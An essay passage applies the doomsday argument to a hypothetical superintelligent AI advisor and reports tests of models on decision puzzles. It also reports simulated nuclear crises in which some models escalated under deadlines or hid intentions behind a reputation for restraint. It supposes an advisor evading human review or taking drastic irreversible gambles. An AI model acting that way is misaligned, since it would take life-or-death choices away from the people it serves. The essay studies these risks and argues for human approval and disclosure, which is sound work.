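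However, if reference classes could be as narrow as we liked, we could never learn anything about a very large universe. Random processes in such a universe will occasionally produce a brain with any given experience, such as measuring the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang and getting about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If your class contains only moments exactly like yours, every moment in it includes the experience of reading 2.7 degrees, whatever the true temperature is, so the reading is no evidence of the true temperature.

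According to *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's final chapter, a slightly wider class solves this problem. The class should include moments a little different from yours, such as ones in which an observer reads a different number. Far more of these moments will contain a reading of 2.7 if that is the true temperature than if it is not.

Bostrom tests inferences by whether they work with a wide range of reference classes. Sound scientific inferences do, but the doomsday argument needs a rather special set, which one may well reject. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* adds that, in Bostrom's view, the choice of reference class may always be partly subjective, much like the choice of starting probabilities.

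This objection means that the doomsday argument is not a proof that everyone must accept. But it doesn't show that choosing the class of all humans is a mistake, so an advisor could still accept the 98% without contradicting itself.

### An advisor without a birth rank

The advisor isn't human, so it has no place in the order of human births. It might try to reason from its users' places instead.

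The advisor met its users because they were alive when it was built, not because it picked them at random from the whole of human history. Their birth ranks would be near 117 billion whether the total number of people was 200 billion or 200 trillion, so those ranks give it no reason to favour H1. If somebody could draw a name at random from a complete list of everyone who will ever live, and drew person number 117 billion, the advisor should update as SSA recommends. Lacki likewise holds that the argument can work for an outside observer even though it fails when we apply it to ourselves.

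If the advisor borrowed its users' ranks, it would also have to decide how many to borrow. If it counted each of a thousand users as a separate draw, it would multiply the odds of H1 by a thousand once for each user. Brewer and colleagues discuss a similar mistake. If Alice is Welsh and meets Bob in Wales, he is probably Welsh too, so she shouldn't treat him as a second random person when she estimates how many people are Welsh. The advisor's users likewise have similar ranks because they live at the same time.

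If the advisor used its own rank in a series of AI systems that keeps doubling, it would get the alarming forecast discussed earlier. But that forecast is about AI systems and doesn't directly predict how many humans there will be.

The advisor's rank would also be unclear. A thousand copies of it might be running at once, and they might count as one observer or a thousand. Counting observer-moments instead doesn't settle the matter, because Bostrom suggests that a mind on a faster computer has more of them per second. If so, the advisor's operators could change its share of the reference class by running it on faster hardware.

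The advisor may not be conscious, but that doesn't necessarily exclude it from the argument. Brewer and colleagues say one could reason the same way about a rock, by asking which other rocks it represents.

Eastmond, in *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds*, argues that no ordinary computer can be conscious. He thinks an endless conscious life is impossible, because nobody could be equally likely to be at any point in it. He sees no reason why a program that produced some conscious moments couldn't be modified to produce them for ever, so he concludes that no program can produce any. This conclusion is far stronger than his premises support, since every real computer eventually stops.

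The advisor should use neither rank to forecast humanity's future and should keep the ordinary 5% estimate. Users who accept SSA and count all humans will still get 98%. The advisor can give them its own estimate and explain why their place among humans leads them to a different one.

### Pereira's argument against superintelligence

One can argue from a different reference class that the advisor will probably never exist. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the fact that other animals greatly outnumber humans. If many of them are conscious, a random observer or observer-moment would probably not be human.

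Pereira's solution is to weight each moment by the size of the mind that has it. Humans could then be typical despite their small numbers, just as water is typical of the Earth's surface even though there are more countries than oceans. He admits we don't yet know whether human minds are large enough for this, and suggests we might one day find out by measuring consciousness.

He then considers AI that would exceed the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that if we create one such system, we or it will probably create many, and together they will have most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. Humans would then be very untypical. Since we should expect to be fairly typical, he concludes that we probably won't create such AI.

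Pereira considers two ways this argument could fail. First, future computers might be used mainly to simulate people like us, which would make human-sized minds common. He doubts this, because a simulation always has less computing power than the world that runs it. Second, superintelligent machines might not be conscious, in which case they wouldn't make us atypical. He isn't convinced by the usual argument for this.

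The conclusion is also weaker than it first looks. It concerns all minds in the universe, so superintelligence could appear on Earth as long as it was rare elsewhere. And it doesn't identify what would stop us from building it. We might destroy ourselves first, or superintelligence might just be very hard to build.

An advisor that already exists can't accept the conclusion as stated, and the same reasoning leads it to the opposite view. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable: superintelligences have 0.1% of all conscious experience, or they have 99.9% of it. A human who follows Pereira's rule becomes 99.9% confident of the first, while a conscious superintelligence becomes 99.9% confident of the second, because it is typical only if the second is true.

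The user and the AI she helped to build could try combining their evidence. Brewer and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities of selecting each reasoner, which gives 0.999 × 0.001 on both hypotheses and returns the pair to even odds. They warn that this works only if the two are like a random pair, which this user and AI are not. Still, the calculation shows that neither should put much trust in a conclusion drawn from their own case alone.

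The advisor would have a further reason for doubt if it was one of the first superintelligences. If many larger successors followed, it too would be untypical, because it would be unusually early and small. By the same reasoning, it could conclude that its own kind will soon disappear, with no more evidence of a particular danger than the doomsday argument gives humans.

### Nobody drew us from an urn

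All these calculations treat a person as if they were drawn at random, but no random procedure assigned people to their centuries. Eastmond reports that Korb and Oliver, and later Sowers, accept a uniform probability of 1/N only where a random procedure produces it, such as drawing balls from an urn.

Eastmond replies by applying the principle of indifference to an imagined list with one label for every human who will ever live. Each label is equally likely to be yours, and each has its own place in the list, so each birth rank is equally likely too.

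Bostrom agrees that no "time-travelling stochastic stork" delivers people at random. Like Brewer and colleagues, he treats SSA only as a rule for assigning probabilities. It doesn't imply that you could have been Leonardo da Vinci. It also doesn't matter that you know much more about yourself than your birth rank. Before any other evidence is considered, SSA makes a person more likely to be American than Swedish, but someone on the Stockholm underground with a Swedish passport should be sure of being Swedish. Their nationality can still be slight evidence about which country is larger.

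Korb and Oliver also objected that the argument's predictions have a poor track record. Suppose 1,000 people live in total, and each predicts that the total will be no more than twice their own rank. Then 501 are right and 499 are wrong, barely better than a coin toss. Bostrom answers that this is the boldest prediction a believer would make at even odds, so we shouldn't expect it to do much better. If each person instead predicts a total of no more than three times their rank, 667 are right, and if they predict no more than thirty times, 967 are right.

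Their third complaint was that a sample of one is too small to tell us much unless we artificially consider only two hypotheses, but their own example suggests otherwise. They treat every total up to 2,048 billion as equally likely and suppose that you are the 60 billionth human. Updating on that birth rank cuts the expected total almost in half, from 1,054 billion to 562 billion. Bostrom gives the first figure as 994 billion, but he leaves out the 60 billion people already born.

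These replies address the demand for a physical draw. Whether 1/N is the right probability is a harder question. Pereira quotes an example from Leslie meant to show that 1/N is right even when the people live at different times. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if all 5,003 people did so, 5,000 would win.

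Lacki thinks the comparison with doomsday fails. The people with emeralds know that both groups will exist and are unsure only which one they belong to, whereas people in the standard doomsday example know roughly where they are and are unsure whether the later group will exist. Lacki's own method compares complete descriptions of history, and under it, as under Neal's, your birth rank is not evidence for one total over the other.

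Lacki also shows that unrestricted use of SSA would lead you to believe solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being. Suppose you start by giving solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If it is true, you were certain to be yourself. If about 109 billion other people have been conscious too, your chance of being this particular person was about 1 in 109 billion. The update therefore raises the probability of solipsism to 99%.

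A defender of SSA can avoid this conclusion by dividing solipsism into many versions, one for each life the only mind might imagine it is living. Each version then gets such a small share of the one-in-a-billion prior that the update leaves solipsism improbable. Lacki accepts this reply, but it depends on spelling out the hypotheses in detail, and he argues that the doomsday argument fails once we do the same for human history. An advisor relying on the 98% would have to explain why it spelled out the hypotheses for solipsism but not for human history.

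### Objections to Gott's version

Lacki's paper takes its title from a parable about Gott's rule, in which a student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher says that, according to Copernicus, we aren't at the centre of things, so we are unlikely to be near the midpoint of human history. With 109 billion births so far, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, but says it could be zero or infinite.

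The teacher's reasoning is as valid as Gott's. Both exclude a small part of history on the grounds that we are probably somewhere else. This is a good reason not to treat Gott's interval as the only one that follows from our being typical. This objection doesn't affect Leslie's version, as Lacki recognises, because that version relies on the factor 1/N, which makes large totals less probable relative to small ones wherever in history we are.

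P. T. Landsberg and J. N. Dewynne applied the doomsday argument to itself in 1997. The argument is now a little over 40 years old. By Gott's rule, it has only about an 8% chance of surviving until the year 2500, while a 200,000-year-old species has about a 0.2% chance of dying out by then. So somebody will probably refute the argument long before humanity ends.

This is awkward for anyone who applies Gott's rule to everything, but predicting a refutation does not supply one. The prediction also leaves out whatever we know about the argument's merits, much as Gott's rule left out the truck of explosives at Stonehenge.

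The philosopher Yann Benétreau-Dupin makes a more serious criticism in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*. He thinks it suspicious that someone who knows nothing about how long humanity will last can get a forecast from a birth rank. He blames the use of a single set of starting probabilities to represent ignorance. An ignorant person, he argues, should instead hold many such sets, update each one separately, and believe only what holds in all of them.

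His example is a family in which the starting probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N^γ, for every γ greater than 1. He says that as γ approaches 1, the upper limit on N at 95% confidence grows without bound, so the family gives no forecast. This seems to be a mistake. After the update, the chance that the total exceeds x is

P(N > x | r) = (r/x)^γ,

so the 95% limit is r × 20^(1/γ). This is never more than 20r, or about 2.34 trillion people, which is Gott's own limit.

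The proposal can still be applied to a wider family, such as one that also includes starting probabilities that are almost flat up to some very large total L. For these, the 95% limit is about r × (L/r)^0.95, or about 500,000 times r if L is a million times r. Since L can be as large as we like, the family as a whole sets no limit.

This blocks Gott's forecast for someone who is completely ignorant, but it does much less against Leslie's version, which starts from evidence. If users think the probability of H1 is between 1% and 20%, the thousandfold update moves that range to between 91% and 99.6%. An advisor that knew a great deal about wars and diseases could hardly claim enough ignorance to avoid the update this way.

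However, the advisor could be unsure which reference class to use and keep both the 5% and the 98% in its family. Its estimate of the chance of a long future if it carries on then ranges from 1.9% to 95%. The same update gives a range of 0.23% to 70% for the gamble.

Benétreau-Dupin lists several rules for choosing between actions in such cases. One can compare the actions under each member of the family, by their worst values, or by their best values. Carrying on is the better choice under all three. A stricter rule prefers an action only if its worst value is better than the other's best. This rule does not settle the choice, since 1.9% is less than 70%.

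But the result depends on updating the gamble as well. If the advisor left the gamble at 70% and compared worst values, it would choose the gamble and think it was being cautious.

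## Whether an AI advisor would accept the argument and act on it

A superintelligent advisor would presumably know all the published objections to the doomsday argument, and it should be better than any person at judging which of them succeed. One might therefore expect it to reject the argument, or at least to avoid a mistake as simple as updating its estimate for one option and not the other.

### Would a superintelligence find the flaw?

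This hope has some basis. People worked out the SIA rebuttal within five years of Leslie's first article, so a faster and more careful reasoner should get further.

But this assumes that the argument has a flaw and that anyone clever enough will recognise it. If the argument is sound, a better reasoner is more likely to accept it. Able people who know the same objections also still disagree. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) reports that "debate continues" over whether Sleeping Beauty should give heads a half or a third, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends a half. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 28% of those who answered the question chose a third, 19% chose a half, and more than half gave another answer.

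The disagreement matters because whether the doomsday argument succeeds depends heavily on SIA. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Neal's method looks like a counterexample, since it keeps the users' 5% without using SIA. But if the paper's claim is roughly right, an advisor that rejected SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher would find it hard to avoid the 98%.

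Philosophy also gives an AI little to learn from. A system that writes faulty code can run it and see it fail. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that current training depends heavily on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can check by experiment or proof. The doomsday argument is an extreme case because H1 and H2 predict the same thing until humanity's 200 billionth birth, which is about 630 years away at today's birth rate.

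Their index is meant to measure this kind of reasoning. Most of the score, 60%, depends on how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts match those of human experts. Another 20% depends on whether the model's probabilities and preferences are consistent with one another, and the last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Random guessing scores 0, and the estimated ceiling is about 91. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 73.6.

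Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, so the remaining gap may soon close. But that would show only that a model judges arguments as the experts do, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. If the experts are wrong about SIA, a model could close the gap by making the same mistake.

Letting a model reason before it answers may not help much either. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tested a few models on 951 rated critiques and found that reasoning first didn't typically improve their performance.

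An advisor might also be superintelligent in some respects and ordinary in others. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers AI that far surpasses people in speed or engineering but still understands the world less well in some ways. Such an advisor could seize the world's nuclear arsenals and yet be no better than Leslie or Bostrom at judging the doomsday argument. Its training data would have included the argument, the replies to it, and some informal stories about AIs that panic over it.

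### Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty

No one appears to have published a test in which a language model chooses a strategy for humanity in light of the doomsday argument. In *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, sphelps proposes related research on what a model can legitimately infer about its own situation and the world that produced it. The available evidence comes mostly from puzzles about Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem.

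*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test from early 2026. Its author asked seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, for their "personal answers" to both puzzles. All seven took only box B and gave heads a probability of one third. The author warns that the wording may have influenced the answers and that a proper test would repeat the questions thousands of times.

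An answer of a third doesn't show that the advisor would reject the doomsday argument. SIA gives that answer and cancels the doomsday update, but SSA can give about a third too, as it did for the sailor's child, if the reference class also includes a great many moments from other people's lives.

A model that reasons this way would still reach 98% in the standard example, where the hypotheses disagree about the size of the whole class. Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher would be a better test, because SIA favours the larger universe and SSA doesn't.

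Claude also sometimes changed its answer when it was shown a series of essays and led through the reasoning. It then became a "double halfer" with 55% confidence. A double halfer gives heads a probability of a half on waking, and still a half after learning that it is Monday. An ordinary halfer would raise the probability to two thirds on learning this, which is a small version of the doomsday update. Claude's view of these puzzles therefore changed within one conversation, though not towards the doomsday argument.

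The Newcomb answers bear on what an advisor would do if it accepted the argument. One-boxing suggests evidential decision theory, and an evidential advisor would reject the gamble. According to the post, Oesterheld and colleagues found in a December 2024 paper that models were more likely to one-box if they were better at decision theory and more capable overall.

However, the same models don't behave like evidential theorists in the smoking lesion problem, where a gene tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, at least in its simplest form, advises against smoking because choosing to smoke is evidence that you have the gene. Six of the seven models said they would smoke, and the other declined to give a personal answer.

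The post's author thinks functional decision theory fits this pattern best. Under that theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of a procedure that a predictor, or a copy of you, may also be running. You take one box because the predictor has modelled your procedure, and you smoke because whether you have the gene doesn't depend on any such model.

One-boxing is less reassuring than it first seemed, because the advisor's gamble involves no predictor or copy. An advisor that follows functional decision theory would presumably treat the gamble as a causal theorist does, and so would want to switch from whichever option it expects to choose. But it would probably refuse to limit humanity to 400 billion births, because the limit, like not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, is good news about a danger but doesn't reduce it.

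It is also unclear how much the models' answers come from reasoning. In one test in the post, box B could hold at most $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is then worth about $991 on average and taking both is worth about $1,010. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated these figures, but only DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, while Grok still took one.

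A commenter on *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one boxing*, an earlier test, suggested that the models had learnt to favour one-boxing from LessWrong and similar sites, where it is the usual view. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the default way and one box when told to ignore philosophers' consensus.

Oesterheld's question set, DTBench, is more rigorous. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing gets 40% of the first group right, and Fable 5 gets 98%. Models are therefore very good at working out what a decision theory recommends in these questions. But an advisor also has to decide which theory to follow, and the 407 questions don't test that.

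The attitude questions do, though some have hidden complications. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses one that asks whether an AI assistant must warn the programmer when it notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends. "No" counts as the causal answer, but an assistant could easily say no for reasons unrelated to its own decision theory.

Training can also change a model's view without giving it any new argument. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that training Kimi K2.6 on such games made it 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. Developers could change an advisor's response to the doomsday gamble in the same way, even if the training didn't mention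 doomsday.

### Simulated nuclear crises

How models behave when they expect to lose may matter more than how they answer puzzles. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 9 open-ended and 12 with a deadline. Their makers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

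GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. On Payne's scale of actions, where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median highest level rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in deadline games.

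All-out nuclear war was still rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident had escalated its chosen action. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games but never started an all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even the smallest.

These results show that a model can seem restrained until it faces a deadline and then take enormous risks. An advisor that accepted the doomsday argument and counted AIs as observers would also think it had very little time.

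The advisor's situation differs in important ways, though. Payne's models were told they were losing, or could see it from the state of the game, and didn't have to infer it from a birth rank. They were also playing against an enemy, so one side's loss was the other's gain, whereas the advisor has no enemy and a failed gamble would kill everyone it is trying to help. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

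A closer test would run the same open-ended scenario twice, changing only one leader's briefing. The second version would add that humanity's place in the order of births implies a 2% chance of survival. If the model took greater risks only in the second run, the doomsday argument would be the likely cause.

Payne also found that models could recognise a weakness in their thinking without acting on it. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then escalated dramatically on the same turn. An advisor could similarly describe every objection to SSA and still ignore them all when choosing a strategy.

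### An advisor that isn't sure

A well-informed advisor would probably be unsure about the doomsday update. Suppose it gives the update a 20% chance of being right and otherwise trusts its users' 5%. Its probability of an early end is then

0.2 × 98.1% + 0.8 × 5% = 23.6%.

This is about 24%, nearly five times the users' estimate, even though the advisor thinks the update is probably wrong. (This and other calculations below with no named source are simple arithmetic for illustration.)

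| Credence in the update | Long future if it carries on | Long future if it gambles, without updating the gamble | Long future if it gambles, with the gamble updated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 86% | 70% | 63% |
| 20% | 76% | 70% | 56% |
| 30% | 67% | 70% | 49% |
| 40% | 58% | 70% | 42% |
| 100% | 1.9% | 70% | 0.2% |

If the advisor mistakenly applies the update only to carrying on, it compares the second column with the third and prefers the gamble once its credence in the update passes about 27%. Turchin's estimate of 40% is above that threshold. If the advisor applies the update to both options, it compares the second column with the fourth, and carrying on is better at every level of credence.

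Doubt about the argument can keep an advisor that uses causal decision theory from gambling. If its credence in the argument is below 27% and it expects to carry on, carrying on still looks better than the gamble, so it has no reason to change its mind.

Doubt has a less welcome effect on an evidential advisor that wants as many lives as possible, because even a small doubt about the doomsday argument can remove the extra caution that the argument produced. When the advisor fully accepted the update, it refused to risk a 30% chance of disaster for a future of 400 trillion people. If it is only 90% confident in the update, it takes that gamble. The gamble leads by about 90 trillion expected lives on the ordinary figures, while carrying on leads by only about 3 trillion on the updated ones. Weighting these leads by 10% and 90% gives the gamble a clear advantage. The advisor would refuse it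 only if its confidence were above about 96%.

The decision to adopt the limit of 400 billion births is even more sensitive to the advisor's credence in the update. On the ordinary figures, the limit doesn't affect humanity's chance of getting past the 200 billionth birth, so an evidential advisor that cares only about that chance would adopt the limit if it gave the update any credence at all. At 20% credence, the limit raises the advisor's estimate of that chance from 76% to 94%. Users can prevent this choice by telling the advisor that they also care how many people live and how well, but they would have to think of doing so in advance.

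Averaging can also hide what the estimate is based on. If the advisor told its users only that it saw a 24% chance of an early end, they might suppose it had found evidence of a new disease or an approaching war, when 19 of the 24 percentage points came from the argument about birth ranks.

### Leaving the decision with people

The simplest safeguard is to leave every irreversible decision to people. The advisor could study the gamble and even recommend it, but could not carry it out until its users agreed.

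An advisor that accepted the standard example would have little reason to object to the delay. If we again spread its 98% risk of extinction over 630 years, the risk during a month's review is about one in 2,000. That is far smaller than the gamble's 30% risk of disaster, which the advisor's users might find a way to reduce.

This reassurance is weaker if the advisor counts AIs as observers and expects a 50% chance of the end each year, as the total doubles. The risk during a month's delay would then be nearly 6%, and the advisor might try to avoid the review. Any rule that requires human approval therefore has to hold even when the advisor thinks delay is dangerous. Operators can't rely on persuading the advisor that there is plenty of time.

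Approval is also worth little if users don't know what they are approving. The advisor should have to give its estimate on ordinary evidence, the size of any anthropic update, and its credence in that update. Users would then see the 5%, the 98% and the 20% instead of only the 24%. They could also ask whether the advisor had applied the same update to the gamble. Failing to do so is the most dangerous mistake, and users could catch it without settling the dispute over SSA.

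An automatic test could look for that mistake too. Cooper and colleagues test consistency by asking separate copies of a model for related probabilities and checking whether the answers fit together. A tester could ask one copy for the chance that humanity survives if it carries on, and another for the chance that humanity survives if it gambles, giving both the same birth rank and the same possible totals. If one answered 2% and the other 70%, that would show that the model was updating its estimate for only one option.

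An advisor's stated reasons might not be its real ones. GPT-5.2 spent most of one of Payne's games building a reputation for restraint, then chose a broad nuclear campaign that it described as "controlled". Disclosure is still useful, because users can judge a stated argument without knowing whether the advisor is sincere. If it gives weak reasons for accepting a 30% risk of extinction, they can reject the recommendation whatever its real motive.

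Developers could also instruct an advisor to treat a persuasive argument for drastic action as a warning sign. Ordinary reasoning about probability can justify this instruction. Suppose that 1 in 100 proposals for drastic action is justified, and that the advisor finds 90% of the justified proposals convincing and 10% of the others. A proposal that convinces it then has only about an 8% chance of being justified.

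Such an instruction has to define "drastic". An advisor that thinks the current course will almost certainly end in extinction might consider a gamble more careful than carrying on. The definition should therefore depend on things people can recognise for themselves, such as whether the action could kill large numbers of people or whether anyone could reverse it, and not on the advisor's estimate of the risk.

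Asking several advisors helps only if they can make different mistakes. Seven models from different companies gave the same answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, possibly because they had learnt from the same texts. If seven advisors all recommended the gamble, they might likewise be repeating a single mistake. If any advisor could act alone, it would take only one to carry out the gamble. With 20 advisors that each had an independent 5% chance of deciding to gamble, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

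### What a ban would cost

A stricter safeguard would forbid the advisor to act on the doomsday argument, or on any theory its users can't understand. Conitzer illustrates the drawbacks of such restrictions in a parable told through the imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants.

In one memoir, the humans are allowed to study the world in their spare time but not to act on theories that ants can't grasp. They discover which fungus is killing the ants, but the colonies collapse anyway. In another, they are only allowed to give the ants information. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease. In a third, they are allowed to act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, which slows the fungus but doesn't stop it. An antifungal treatment would have worked, but it is too far beyond what an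 ant could understand.

Conitzer doesn't conclude that the humans should be free to do whatever they like. In an earlier memoir, the humans were built to enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed enormous numbers of anteaters and release them beside the ants' colonies. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they couldn't have imagined an anteater farm.

The doomsday argument differs from the fungus in that users can follow it, as the example of the two urns shows, even if they can't agree on whether it works. So a ban on theories that people can't understand wouldn't stop the advisor from acting on it. A ban on all reasoning about one's own place among observers would stop the advisor, but it would also prevent it from correcting ordinary mistakes, such as trusting a record of past dangers that only survivors could have compiled.

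It would be better to let the advisor reason freely but restrict what it may do without permission. In the standard example, we would lose very little by doing this, because people could approve the disease laboratories for ordinary reasons.

In another of Conitzer's memoirs, a council of humans can't agree on what ants would want if they understood physics. An advisor might similarly claim that its users would approve the gamble if they understood anthropic reasoning as well as it did. But the advisor doesn't need to guess, because it can explain the doomsday argument to its users and ask them.

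Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that it would require solving every problem in philosophy. But he notes that computer scientists often find good approximate methods for problems they can't solve exactly and efficiently. Requiring permission for irreversible acts is one such method, because it doesn't depend on whether SSA or SIA is correct.

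The restriction would do the most harm when the advisor was right but couldn't explain why. Conitzer's humans could have tried the antifungal on one colony first, and the ants could have seen that the colony survived even if they never understood the reason. People could often judge an advisor's remedies the same way, by allowing a small trial. But some remedies can't be tried on a small scale, and some dangers would leave no time for a trial. In those cases, people might refuse the only action that would save them, and an advisor that followed the restriction would have to accept their decision.
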